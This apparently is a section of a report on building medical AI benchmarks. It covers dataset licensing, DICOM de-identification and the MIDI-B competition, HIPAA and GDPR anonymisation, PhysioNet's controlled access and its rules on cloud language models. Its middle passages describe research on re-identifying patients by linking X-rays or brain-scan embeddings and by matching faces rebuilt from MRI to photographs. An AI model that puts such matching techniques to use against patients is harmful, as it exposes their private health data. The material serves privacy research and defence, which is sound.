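Unclear terms are harder to manage when a benchmark draws on several sources. Suppose a team assembles 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are under CC BY 4.0, 300 under CC BY-SA 4.0, 200 under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 and 100 under a hospital's data use agreement that forbids sharing.

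The team cannot put the hospital's 100 images in a public download. It can instead tell users how to get them from the hospital after signing the agreement, much as a pointer release gives links instead of images. If the agreement also covers anything derived from the images, the team may need the hospital's approval to publish its own labels for them.

For the other 900 images, it matters whether the team keeps the sources separate or merges them. Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work* compares a collection to a TV dinner, in which each food has its own compartment, and an adaptation to a smoothie. In a collection, every image keeps its original licence, and the team licenses only what it added, such as an introduction or its arrangement of the cases. A company testing a product could then use the 700 images that have no non-commercial term and leave out the other 200.

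Now suppose the team blends material from all three sources into composite cases whose parts nobody can separate. CC BY material can go into an adaptation under either of the other two licences. But an adaptation of CC BY-SA material must be licensed under CC BY-SA, and an adaptation of CC BY-NC-SA material must be licensed under CC BY-NC-SA. No single licence can meet both requirements, because CC BY-SA allows commercial use and CC BY-NC-SA forbids it. The team could merge the 400 CC BY images with either the 300 or the 200, but it could not share a merged version of all 900 without extra permission.

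The EU's database right makes even collecting the images together riskier. Under version 4.0, a new database that includes a substantial part of a share-alike database can count as adapted material if its maker holds a database right in it, although the individual images do not. A European team that packages the 300 and the 200 images as one database may therefore have to release the package under two incompatible licences. It would be safer to offer each source as a separate download, with a script that joins them on the user's computer. Users who keep the joined set to themselves have no share-alike duty, though the non-commercial term still applies to the 200.

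Mixed terms are also a reason for the team to report a separate score for each source, which takes almost no extra work. Suppose a published model gets 90% on the first 700 images and 60% on the remaining 300, for an overall score of 81%. A company that can lawfully test only on the first 700 can't compare its own result with the model's if the team published only the 81%.

MEDFLOW-BENCH is a real case with simpler terms. It lists the licence for each of its five datasets: two are CC0, two are CC BY and one, a set of breast pathology slides, is CC BY-NC. None has a share-alike term, so this conflict does not arise. A company that follows the TCIA rules can test on 1,346 of the 1,459 cases, since the other 113 come from the non-commercial slides.

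### Journal cases and clinical references

A benchmark's makers can license a publisher's material, but the licence may not let them share it. SDBench's users can license its cases from the journal, but researchers in a November 2026 study could not release their full set of cases on any terms.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) draws its test cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors use to diagnose and treat conditions. The team, mostly at Google Research, worked with the publisher and had 436 of its articles. A language model broke each article into diagnostic criteria and treatment decisions, then wrote patient scenarios with reference answers. Automated checks then compared the scenarios with the source text. This process produced 4,561 scenarios, and 3,200 of them form the main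 benchmark.

The team licensed the articles from BMJ Publishing Group, so it cannot currently release them or the scenarios. The paper includes the prompts, data formats, pipeline details and some example scenarios. Outsiders can therefore apply the method to other guidelines, but they cannot check the reported results. These include a best score of 84.6% for a Gemini model without access to the BMJ articles, and a rise in nine primary care physicians' adherence to the guidance from 50.5% to 70.0% with AI help.

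A licence from BMJ would not be enough to recreate the benchmark either. BMJ keeps updating its articles, and the team used versions from December 2025, July 2026 and September 2026. The pipeline produced 32,621 scenarios from the US articles, and the team sampled the main 3,200 from these. Another team that ran the same prompts on the same articles would probably get differently worded scenarios and a different sample, so it would need the original files to reproduce the scores.

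Copyright alone might not prevent the release. It does not protect medical facts, so anyone may write a scenario in which the correct answer is the recommended drug for a condition. But these scenarios and their answers follow the articles closely, and thousands of them together might reproduce a good deal of protected text or structure. A publisher's contract can also forbid uses that copyright would allow. Bergamaschi and colleagues mention only the licence and do not describe its terms.

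A benchmark based on openly licensed guidelines would avoid the problem, but its makers would have to find guidelines as broad and as good as BMJ Best Practice. The BMJ guidelines were useful partly because they have paired US and international editions and regular updates. The team used the paired editions to build 731 pairs of scenarios on regional differences, and the updates to build 630 scenarios on recent changes in guidance.

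### Why publishers and hospitals restrict reuse

A publisher that sells a clinical reference has a commercial reason to withhold a large set of questions and answers drawn from it. Some rights holders instead allow non-commercial use for free and charge companies for commercial use. In its notes on the non-commercial term, Creative Commons says that rights holders commonly choose the term for this reason, but warns that it may not fully protect their income because exceptions to copyright can permit some commercial uses. Free non-commercial copies can also reduce sales.

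Reinke and colleagues say hospitals have other concerns, including cautious ethics boards, inconsistent assessments of legal risk and too little support for managing data. They also think many competition organisers lack access to legal advice, and so add an agreement without noticing that it contradicts the licence. The resulting terms are often more restrictive than the organisers intended.

Some of the caution is reasonable. Reinke and colleagues cite recent bans on studies that use NHANES, a US public health survey, as evidence that people can misuse open data. Public licences are also permanent. If a hospital finds a patient's name in a scan after releasing it under CC BY, it can take the file down, but it cannot withdraw the copyright permission from people who already have copies. It would have to rely on privacy law or their goodwill.

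A restrictive copyright licence does little to protect patients' privacy. A non-commercial term does not stop an academic from trying to identify a patient, whereas a data use agreement can forbid it. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* also warns that a stricter licence may limit reuse by people without preventing use by AI, since copyright exceptions in some countries allow training without permission. A hospital worried about its patients would do better to remove identifying details, control access, and choose the copyright terms separately.

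## How are patients' identities removed from medical images, and can they be recovered?

A medical image can reveal a patient's identity through the text stored with it, any text printed on it, and the anatomy it shows. Software can remove most of the text, but anatomy is harder to anonymize because software can also rebuild a patient's face from a head scan and can often match two chest X-rays of the same person.

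### Cleaning a DICOM study

Most hospital scanners save images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, which stores patient and scanner details alongside the pixels. One examination, called a study, can produce hundreds of files. Each file stores these details in its own header, so the patient's name has to be removed from every file.

Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Image De-Identification Resources*, describe a test set of scans with invented patients. A de-identification tool has to handle details like those in the file of one such patient, Tim Sanchez, who was born on July 1, 1972, had a scan on August 5, 2018, and was referred by a doctor named Paul Turner.

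The tool starts with the standard fields. Each has a fixed number, such as (0010,0010) for the patient's name and (0010,0030) for the birth date, so the tool can find it without reading the contents. The DICOM standard gives an action for each sensitive field, such as deleting it, emptying it or putting in a dummy value. The tool can't delete them all, because a file is invalid if certain fields have no value.

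Staff can type free text into some standard fields, so a study description may have a doctor's name beside the reason for the scan. The de-identification tool has to remove the identifying words and keep the medical ones.

Manufacturers also add private fields, which they often document poorly. A private field may hold a scanner setting that researchers need or another copy of the patient's name. Many hospitals delete all private fields. The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) instead keeps a public list of the private fields its curators have found, with a decision on how to handle each one.

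The tool next shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so the gaps between scans stay the same, and it uses a different shift for each patient. Sanchez's accession number, the hospital's reference for the examination, begins with 20180805, the date of the scan. If the tool shifted the dates but left the accession number unchanged, anyone could work out the shift and recover every other date in his record.

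Each study, series and image also has a unique identifier, which other files use to refer to it. A file with a tumour outline, for example, gives the identifier of the scan it belongs to. The tool must replace each identifier with a new one and use that same replacement in every file where the original appears. Otherwise the outline no longer points to its scan, and a benchmark loses a reference answer.

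Some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, print the patient's name on the image. The tool searches for such text with character recognition, picks out the words that identify someone and covers them. It should leave harmless labels visible, such as the letter that marks the patient's left side.

The last step applies to head scans, because software can build a model of the face by joining the skin's outline across the slices of a CT or MRI scan. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes two ways to prevent this. Skull-stripping deletes everything except the brain, while defacing removes or masks only the face. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* describes mri_reface, a tool that replaces the patient's face with an average one. Skull-stripping would make the scans useless for a benchmark on skull fractures, and defacing could do the same for one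 on the eyes or sinuses.

TCIA's curators then check the headers and pixels by eye. Rutherford and colleagues consider manual inspection unreliable for large collections but report that automatic tools often miss identifiers, so they recommend using both.

### Photographs, slides, video and reports

A skin photograph can show a face, a tattoo or an unusual scar, and the phone that took it may have stored the time and place in the file. Cropping the picture to the lesion removes most of this, but it also removes the surrounding skin, which a doctor might use for comparison.

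The scanner that digitises a pathology slide often also photographs the slide's paper label, which may show a name, case number or barcode. If the file name does not repeat the case number, deleting the label photograph removes these identifiers without changing the tissue image.

Endoscopy recordings can show the patient's face or the staff before the camera enters the body and after it leaves. They may also include sound and a name in the corner of the screen. The hospital has to cut the footage from outside the body, remove the sound and cover the name in every frame.

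Written reports can mention relatives, employers or an accident that made the local news, and a search for names and dates will miss some of these details. Releasing reports and images separately may not prevent someone from matching them. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines an attack that uses public models to match chest X-rays to their reports. Developers train these models on pairs of images and reports, so the models learn which report fits which image.

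### The two US routes

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. The first, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove:

- names, areas smaller than a state (with an exception for some three-digit ZIP codes), dates other than the year, and ages over 89
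- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images"
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

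The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get. The expert must document the methods and results. This route may let a hospital keep details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as the month of a scan. However, the rule sets no numerical limit for "very small", so two experts could disagree about the same dataset.

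Safe Harbor is easier to apply, but it is unclear whether its wording covers head scans. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* treats defacing as critical and cites Safe Harbor's clause on full-face photographs and comparable images. However, *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that speakers discussed whether a brain scan counts as a "comparable image". A hospital does not have to settle this question if it defaces its scans.

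### Anonymous and pseudonymous data in Europe

European law has no such list. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the regulation does not apply to anonymous data. Data are pseudonymous if the hospital has replaced names with codes but someone could reverse this with extra information. heise online's *European Data Protection Board* gives the usual example, a separate table that links each code to a real identity. The data are still personal for a hospital that keeps the table.

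In *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case, the EU's highest court held that whether coded data are personal can depend on who has them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, has since drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines give the example of a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute has no realistic way to identify the patients, the data can be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal for the hospital.

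The test is harder to pass for a public benchmark, because anyone can download it. The hospital would have to consider what many kinds of recipients could do, and the EDPB's list of possible recipients includes journalists, rogue employees and cybercriminals. The EDPB also advises against treating a contract that forbids re-identification as equal to a legal ban.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymity. No Record Isolation means that no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can connect a record to the same person's record in another dataset. No Inference means that nobody can use the data to learn something specific about a person that they could not have learned from general knowledge. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous. If the data fail any of them, the hospital has to examine whether anyone could realistically single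 out a patient. The likelihood of that must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

Almost any set of scans will fail the first criterion, since no two patients' scans have the same pixels. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) makes a similar point about detailed clinical and genetic profiles. Image benchmarks will therefore usually need the further examination. If even one patient remains identifiable, the hospital must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that patient's record separately. A dataset that meets the US Safe Harbor standard could still be personal data in the EU.

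The guidelines are a draft that the EDPB adopted for public consultation on July 7, 2026, so the final wording may differ.

### Testing removal with false identities

Testing whether a tool removes patients' names from medical images requires images that contain names, but hospitals cannot publish real ones. The US National Cancer Institute's Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) project therefore puts false identities into real images.

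Rutherford and colleagues started with TCIA scans that had already been de-identified. They added invented names, dates and numbers to the headers, in places where TCIA's curators had found real leaks before. They used real addresses from public datasets, because some tools can recognise and ignore fake ones. They also printed false details onto the picture itself in a small number of X-rays and mammograms. The dataset has 53,581 image files from 538 patients.

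The team logged every insertion with the action that would undo it, and used this log as the answer key. A script compares a tool's output with the key using ten kinds of check, which cover both privacy, such as whether the tool removed a name, and usefulness, such as whether it kept the harmless words around the name. The data, key and script are all public, so anyone can test another tool in the same way.

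*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of MIDI-B, a 2024 competition that used this material. Eighty people registered and ten teams finished. In the final test, each team had a week to process 29,660 files from 322 patients and could submit only once. The score was the number of correct actions divided by the number required. An error that recurred across a series of images counted once.

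The scores ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%. They overstate how well the tools performed, because the easy checks far outnumbered some of the hard ones. Seven of the ten kinds of check appear below.

| What the script checked | Number of checks | Lowest error rate of any team | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying text on the picture hidden | 15 | 0% | 80% |
| Identifying text removed from the header | 5,816 | 1.8% | 23% |
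| Harmless header text kept | 254,949 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Other pixels left unchanged | 29,471 | 0% | 2.9% |
| Dates changed | 2,306 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Patient numbers replaced consistently | 429 | 0% | 22% |
| Linked identifiers replaced consistently | 40,633 | 0% | 17% |

The winning team made only 433 errors in 581,265 checks, but 142 of those errors were failures to remove identifying header text. The team also failed to hide identifying text on the image in 11 of the 15 cases, which lowered its score by about 0.002 percentage points.

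Pei and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores by averaging the success rates for the ten kinds of check, so that each kind counted equally. The winner's score fell from 99.93% to 92.39%, which moved it to eighth place. The third-placed team moved up to first, with 99.79%. (One team's recalculated score, 99.42%, does not match its listed errors, which imply about 97.6%, but correcting it leaves first and eighth place unchanged.) The new ranking also has a weakness, because a tenth of the score now depends on 15 cases.

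Free text caused many of the remaining errors. One study description gave a breast mass as the reason for the scan, followed by a number formatted like a US social security number. One submitted tool deleted the word "mass" and kept the number. Another tool covered a patient's last name on an image but left the first name visible. All ten teams also made errors in the categories based on HIPAA's list, ranging from 6 to 237 errors per team.

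MIDI-B's results may overstate how well the tools would work elsewhere. Most teams searched for identifiers with hand-written text patterns and adjusted them to the competition's validation data, which were in English. A hospital in another country, or one with different scanners, would probably need new patterns. The script also checked only that dates had changed, so a tool could pass even if it shifted the dates of two scans of the same patient by different amounts. None of its ten checks covered faces or other anatomy.

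### Linking two images of the same patient

Even after all identifying text is removed, the image itself remains. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible attacks. Linking means establishing that two records belong to the same person, who may remain unknown. Re-identification goes further and uses a named record to find out who that person is.

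Neural networks can usually tell whether two chest X-rays come from the same patient. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) describes a network trained on pairs of X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. It was right 95.55% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.994, meaning that it almost always gave a same-patient pair a higher score than a different-patient pair. *X-ray Recognition* (2023) also reported high accuracy, with a network that learned to place one patient's images close together and other patients' images further apart.

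Judging whether two X-rays come from the same patient is much easier than finding a patient's X-ray in a large collection. If a network wrongly matched 4.45% of different-patient pairs, comparing one new X-ray with one image from each of 30,805 patients would produce about 1,370 false matches. But ranking the candidates works far better than accepting every apparent match. According to *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), a later study by Macpherson and colleagues used over a million X-rays, and the top-ranked image came from the right patient 97.6% of the time.

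Recent work on brain scans has extended the attack to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces from each scan. Some teams share embeddings to avoid releasing the scans themselves. Bajar and colleagues tested the embeddings of five public models on two sets of repeated scans, one with 150 people and the other with 69. For each scan, they looked for the closest embedding among all the others. With the most revealing model, the closest one came from the same person up to 99% of the time in the smaller set and over 90% of the time in the larger one, even though nobody had trained the models to recognise people. The embeddings also revealed the patient's recorded sex, with a balanced accuracy of 90.9% in one set and 95.5% in the other.

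These rates come from small groups in which every search had a correct match. An attacker with a stranger's scan would not know whether that person was in the dataset. Bajar and colleagues, discussing earlier studies of this kind, note that similar scanner settings can also make scans look alike.

Defacing does little to prevent this attack, because the match relies on the brain. Bajar and colleagues cite their own earlier test of four defacing methods, in which 66–73% of people could still be matched from brain features after defacing.

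Several teams have tried to hide patients' identities by altering the image itself. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* reports that one method, PriCheXy-Net, warps chest X-rays slightly and cuts a matching network's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.577, where 0.5 is chance. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) goes further by blocking the regions that reveal identity and having a generative model redraw the image from the remaining medical information. *LAPIS* (2026) is a newer attempt at anonymising chest X-rays. Any such method has a serious drawback for a benchmark, because the reference diagnosis describes the original image and somebody would have to check that it still fits the altered one.

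Fully synthetic images carry a related risk because a generator can memorise the patients in its training data. *CheXGenBench* (2025) tests for this by estimating how likely a generated X-ray and a real one are to show the same patient, using the kind of matching network that the 2021 study introduced.

Benchmark makers can also use the same linking software to find patients who appear in both the training data and the test split under different codes, which a search of the headers would miss.

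### Putting a name to a scan

An attacker can identify the person in a scan only by matching it to something already labeled with that person's name. Researchers worry most about faces because many people have named photographs online, while few have named chest X-rays or brain scans there.

*Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 182 people, aged from 30 to over 90, who had had a brain MRI for a Mayo Clinic study of ageing. The researchers photographed each person's face with an iPad, made pictures of the face from the MRI scan, and used free face-recognition software to match the pictures with the photographs. Earlier studies had used a commercial Microsoft service, but Microsoft has since begun restricting access to it.

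*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the free software ranked the right person first in up to 59% of cases, and commercial systems did so in 92–98%. Other kinds of scan also reveal faces. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* cites earlier success rates of up to 42% for PET and about 80% for CT.

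These experiments were easier than a real attack because every scan had a matching photograph in the set and the set was small. The National Cancer Institute's workshop summary also distinguishes two directions of search. An attacker who has a photograph of a neighbour and looks for the neighbour's scan in a research dataset has a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. An attacker who has a stranger's scan and wants a name may have to search the whole population, which is much harder.

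*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* used a simulation to estimate how often defaced scans can be re-identified as the number of candidates grows. Pernet and colleagues quote the results: 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The success rate is about 15 times what random guessing would achieve in the smallest group and about 260 times in the largest, so defacing leaves some information about the face. Details released with a scan, such as the patient's age, sex and city, also affect the risk because an attacker can use them to shorten the list of candidates.

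Pernet and colleagues asked experts to rate 34 kinds of brain data from 1 to 5 on the likelihood of naming a person and, separately, of distinguishing that person from others. Unaltered MRI and CT scans got 4 for naming and 5 for distinguishing, and were the only kind the group classed as identifiable. Defaced scans got 2 and 4. The experts gave low naming scores mainly because no large public collection links brain scans to names.

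A medical benchmark should not rely on those ratings without further checks. The experts assumed brains and skulls without visible abnormalities, but a diagnostic benchmark may consist mostly of scans from patients with tumours, fractures or rare malformations. They also left out age, sex and other details that usually accompany a scan. Only seven people took part in the discussion of structural scans, where the group lowered the naming score for defaced images from 3 to 2. All seven were co-authors, and many neuroimaging researchers have an interest in making scans easier to share.

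The main disagreement is about hospital archives, which link scans to names. Pernet and colleagues argue that an attacker is not reasonably likely to use these archives, because hospitals control and monitor access to them. The EDPB also generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of weak security or past breaches, so Pernet and colleagues' argument would be hard to make for a hospital whose records were recently stolen.

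Pernet and colleagues also object to the use of "re-identification" in many studies that show only that two scans match. They fear that a hospital's data protection officer will read the word in a title and refuse to share data. The complaint is fair for most of the brain-scan and X-ray experiments, including the 2021 study, which claimed to recover patients' identity but matched images without naming anyone. It does not apply to the face experiments, where a photograph with a name would be enough to identify a patient.

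### What removal does to measurements and scores

Stronger privacy measures can damage the data. For defacing, the best evidence comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that shares its brain scans. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* describes how a committee reviewed 11 methods and tested four on 183 scans from 61 participants. The committee ran ADNI's usual measurements, including one of brain shrinkage over time, on the original and defaced versions. The differences were small enough that it recommended defacing. It chose the tool mri_reface, mainly because mri_reface had not altered the brain in any image.

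A useful comparison of de-facing tools has to measure both privacy and damage to the scan, since a tool that does nothing leaves every measurement intact. *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues, 2025) measures both. It used photographs of 207 people to test how often face recognition still found the right scan after de-facing, and 300 ADNI participants as a second dataset.

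Defacing may change a model's score substantially even when it changes brain measurements only slightly. A diagnostic model may use the whole image, including the parts that defacing removes, and may not have been trained on scans with a missing or average face. Suppose a benchmark has 200 head scans and defacing cuts into the abnormality in six of them. A model that had diagnosed all six correctly could lose up to 3 percentage points of accuracy for reasons unrelated to its ability. Only the hospital has both versions of the scans, so it would have to run a model on each and publish the difference.

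Covering text can also remove medical information. In MIDI-B, one tool covered the words "SEMI-UPRIGHT" on an image as if they were personal information. Radiologists use such labels because a patient's posture changes how the heart and any fluid in the chest appear. Deleting header fields can do similar harm. For example, the usual PET measure of tracer uptake in tissue can't be calculated without the patient's body weight. TCIA keeps weight, height, age and sex for such reasons, although they make patients slightly easier to identify.

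Shifting dates doesn't affect most measurements if the tool shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount. Otherwise, the errors can be large and hard to notice. Suppose a tumour grows by 6 millimetres between two scans 90 days apart. If the tool moves the first scan back by 100 days and the second by 130, the gap becomes 60 days and the tumour appears to grow 50% faster than it did. Even a consistent shift removes some information, such as the season, which could matter in a benchmark on flu or pneumonia.

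Users can allow for such effects only if they know how the dataset's makers de-identified the images. In their review of imaging competitions, Reinke and colleagues found that 40% of tasks did not report a de-identification procedure. A team that finds a blank rectangle on an X-ray in one of those datasets, or a PET scan file without the patient's body weight, cannot tell whether the information was removed on purpose, lost by mistake or never recorded.

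## Who can use benchmark data held under controlled access?

De-identification leaves some risk that a scan or detailed history could be linked to a person, so many hospitals also use controlled access, releasing the data only to users who register, qualify or get approval. Other teams can repeat a benchmark built on the data only if they pass those checks and use models that the data's terms allow.

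PhysioNet is the best-known host of controlled-access data. The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology runs it with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and it has more than 250,000 registered users from over 180 countries. Most of its resources are open to everyone, but access is restricted for the full MIMIC hospital records, which SDBench uses alongside its journal cases.

### How PhysioNet grants access

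PhysioNet has three levels of controlled access. For restricted data, a registered user only has to sign a data use agreement. For credentialed data, which include MIMIC, PhysioNet's staff must also vet the user. For contributor-review data, a credentialed user must also submit a project plan, and the team that contributed the data decides whether to approve it.

Applicants for MIMIC must complete a free course on research with human subjects and submit the training report. They also describe themselves and their research, and staff check that they have a legitimate interest in the data. MIMIC's instructions require students and postdocs to name their supervisor. Other applicants must name a reference, such as a colleague, if their institution's website does not list them. As PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains, everyone who uses the data needs their own approval, so a professor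 cannot share the files with a class or with an unapproved colleague on the same project.

PhysioNet's ten-clause agreement requires users to keep the data secure and forbids them to share access or try to identify patients. Users must report any identifying detail they come across and may use the data only for lawful scientific research. A company can do research with MIMIC, but it would be hard to defend a test whose only purpose was to produce a marketing claim.

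Another clause of the agreement requires anyone who openly publishes results to put the code that produced them in a repository open to researchers. Developers who openly publish an evaluation on MIMIC but offer their code only on request would therefore not comply.

### What a benchmark built on MIMIC can release

Benchmark makers can share what they derive from MIMIC only through PhysioNet, so they have to release it separately from the rest of their benchmark. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) applies this rule to trained models as well as datasets.

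*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built from 154,834 emergency visits, in which a model predicts a patient's diagnoses from what the record showed on admission. The code is public, but only credentialed users can get the dataset and the weights of the team's fine-tuned model. That model has the best score on the benchmark, so people without credentials cannot rerun the leading baseline.

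Prompts can also contain patient text, because researchers often include a few solved cases as examples. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) describes public code that contains no report text. The code stores question identifiers and a fixed random seed, and picks the examples from the user's own copy of the data at run time. A credentialed user gets exactly the same prompts, and anyone else can still read how the code builds them.

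It is less clear whether teams can publish a model's answers. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians* (2026), which presents a MIMIC-based benchmark, releases model outputs and scores openly on the grounds that they contain no patient-level data. The radiology researchers withhold any output that quotes a report. Both choices may be right for their tasks, since a model that answers questions about a report often copies from it. But another team that needed the radiology baselines' answers to individual cases would have to rerun the 13 models.

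Li and colleagues are inconsistent about who can access the grader model's stored decisions. One appendix to their paper places them in the public code repository, while another restricts them to credentialed users.

PhysioNet's editors aim to give a first decision on a submission within six weeks, but they will not fully review most machine learning models until a peer-reviewed journal or conference has published the work. Readers of a preprint may therefore wait months for the weights of a MIMIC-trained baseline. PhysioNet also forbids researchers to publish individual MIMIC notes or images in papers without the patient's explicit consent, so they usually cannot show readers a real case that a model got wrong. PhysioNet suggests using invented examples instead.

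### Company-run models and the ban on sharing

The ban on sharing access causes the most trouble for teams that test language models. Many of the strongest models run only on a company's servers, so a team has to send patient records to the company to test them.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out sending MIMIC data to companies such as OpenAI through their APIs (the connections that let one program use another) or putting it into ChatGPT. It suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude.

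PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 24, 2025), endorses no service. PhysioNet repeats the ban, strongly recommends models that researchers run themselves, and requires that no outside service retain the data. Teams that use a cloud service should verify that it stores nothing, does not train on the data, and does not let staff read it. PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as retaining nothing may still log or cache text, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify.

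PhysioNet's guidance says that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs, but it also gives conditions for doing so. These statements are consistent only if a service that stores nothing and shows the text to nobody does not count as a third party with access, which PhysioNet implies but does not state.

Research teams have interpreted the rule differently. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) kept all patient text on the researchers' own hardware or on a rented server they controlled. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) used company models, but only through Vertex AI and Azure. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* mostly used services named in the 2023 guidance. It also used Cohere's API, which was not among them, after the researchers judged it safe, and occasionally connected to OpenAI directly.

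*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* reports a test of chatbots on MIMIC records. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces because they wanted to evaluate the versions anyone can use. A team that strictly follows PhysioNet's guidance may feel unable to repeat the study this way.

### Comparing an open-weight model with a company's model

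Suppose three credentialed researchers want to compare two models on 500 MIMIC discharge summaries. One model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, while the other is available only through a company's servers. The table shows how the work differs between the two models.

| Stage | Open-weight model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Find a server with enough memory | Find a service that meets all three of PhysioNet's conditions, and keep proof of the settings |
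| Running the cases | The summaries stay on machines the team controls | The company's servers receive all 500 summaries |
| Doubt about data handling | The team can inspect its own server | The team must drop the model |
| Rerun a year later | Load the same weights and software | Check the company's policies again, and hope that it still offers the same model |

The hardware does not have to be enormous. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* ran models with up to 72 billion parameters on one server with four graphics cards, and its completed jobs took about 155 hours of graphics-card time. The largest open-weight models need much more hardware.

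The rule covers every model that reads the summaries, including the grader. If the benchmark's standard grader is a company's model, the team has to clear it in the same way or replace it with an open-weight one. A replacement keeps the text in-house but changes the scoring, so the new scores may not be comparable with the published ones. SDBench's o4-mini gatekeeper raises the same problem. The hindsight researchers could not use it because they sent no MIMIC text to outside services, a restriction they describe as their own choice.

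If the team cannot find an acceptable service, it could test the company's model on invented cases, but the two models would then be answering different questions. It could also hide the patient data from the company's model. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of predicting whether an intensive-care patient's organs will get worse within 12 hours. GPT-5 received the task description, the patient's current risk category and the types of measurement available, but no actual values. A local model applied GPT-5's advice to the patient's data and made the decision. This is a sensible design for a hospital, but the score measures the two models together and cannot show how GPT-5 would have done alone.

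Li and colleagues carried out a full comparison for EarlyDx. They ran the open-weight models and the grader on their own machines. They used GPT-5.5 through Azure with human review disabled, and Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic under a zero-retention agreement. They report verifying that neither provider kept the inputs, trained on them or routinely had people review them.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of recorded diagnoses that it finds. Without examples or extra training, GPT-5.5 scored 0.40 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 0.37, so a team restricted to local models would have had only a slightly lower F1. The gap was wider in the share of recorded diagnoses found, which was 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for GLM-5.2. Claude's F1 was only 0.28 because it also listed many diagnoses that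 were not in the reference answers.

Li and colleagues stored the grader's decisions so that other teams can recompute the scores without contacting any company. To check that GPT-5.5 gives those answers, though, a team would still need access to the same model on acceptable terms.

### The 2025 country restrictions

Some researchers cannot get the data, however carefully they would handle it. A US Justice Department rule restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk to certain countries and to people or organisations connected with those countries ("covered persons"). The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and full enforcement began on July 8.

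A week later, on July 15, PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced blocks on certain unnamed controlled-access datasets. The blocks apply to people who connect from or are affiliated in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and to anyone else classed as a covered person. PhysioNet describes the blocks as a legal obligation, not a judgment on anyone's research.

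According to Healthcare Law Insights, the rule may still cover health records that meet the US standard for de-identification. The research office of Washington University in St. Louis says that a covered person may generally use the data while in the United States but loses that right on leaving. A visiting researcher who is a covered person could therefore help build a benchmark in Boston but be unable to rerun it from home.

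Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* stresses that the rule applies only in specific circumstances and not to every international collaboration. Researchers in the six countries can still run a benchmark's public code on other data, but they cannot check a published score themselves if PhysioNet blocks their access to the dataset behind it.

### How long approval takes

PhysioNet says that approval typically takes one to two weeks. In April 2022, however, it warned of delays of up to 45 days because it had received many applications. On June 18, 2026, it warned of significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group, but did not give a number of days.

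The workload is heavy because people check the applications. ORCID (2022), a nonprofit that gives researchers permanent identifiers, reported that PhysioNet's staff reviewed about 350 applications a week. At that rate, a 45-day wait would mean a queue of about 2,250 applications. PhysioNet then had just over 49,000 user accounts, about a fifth of today's number.

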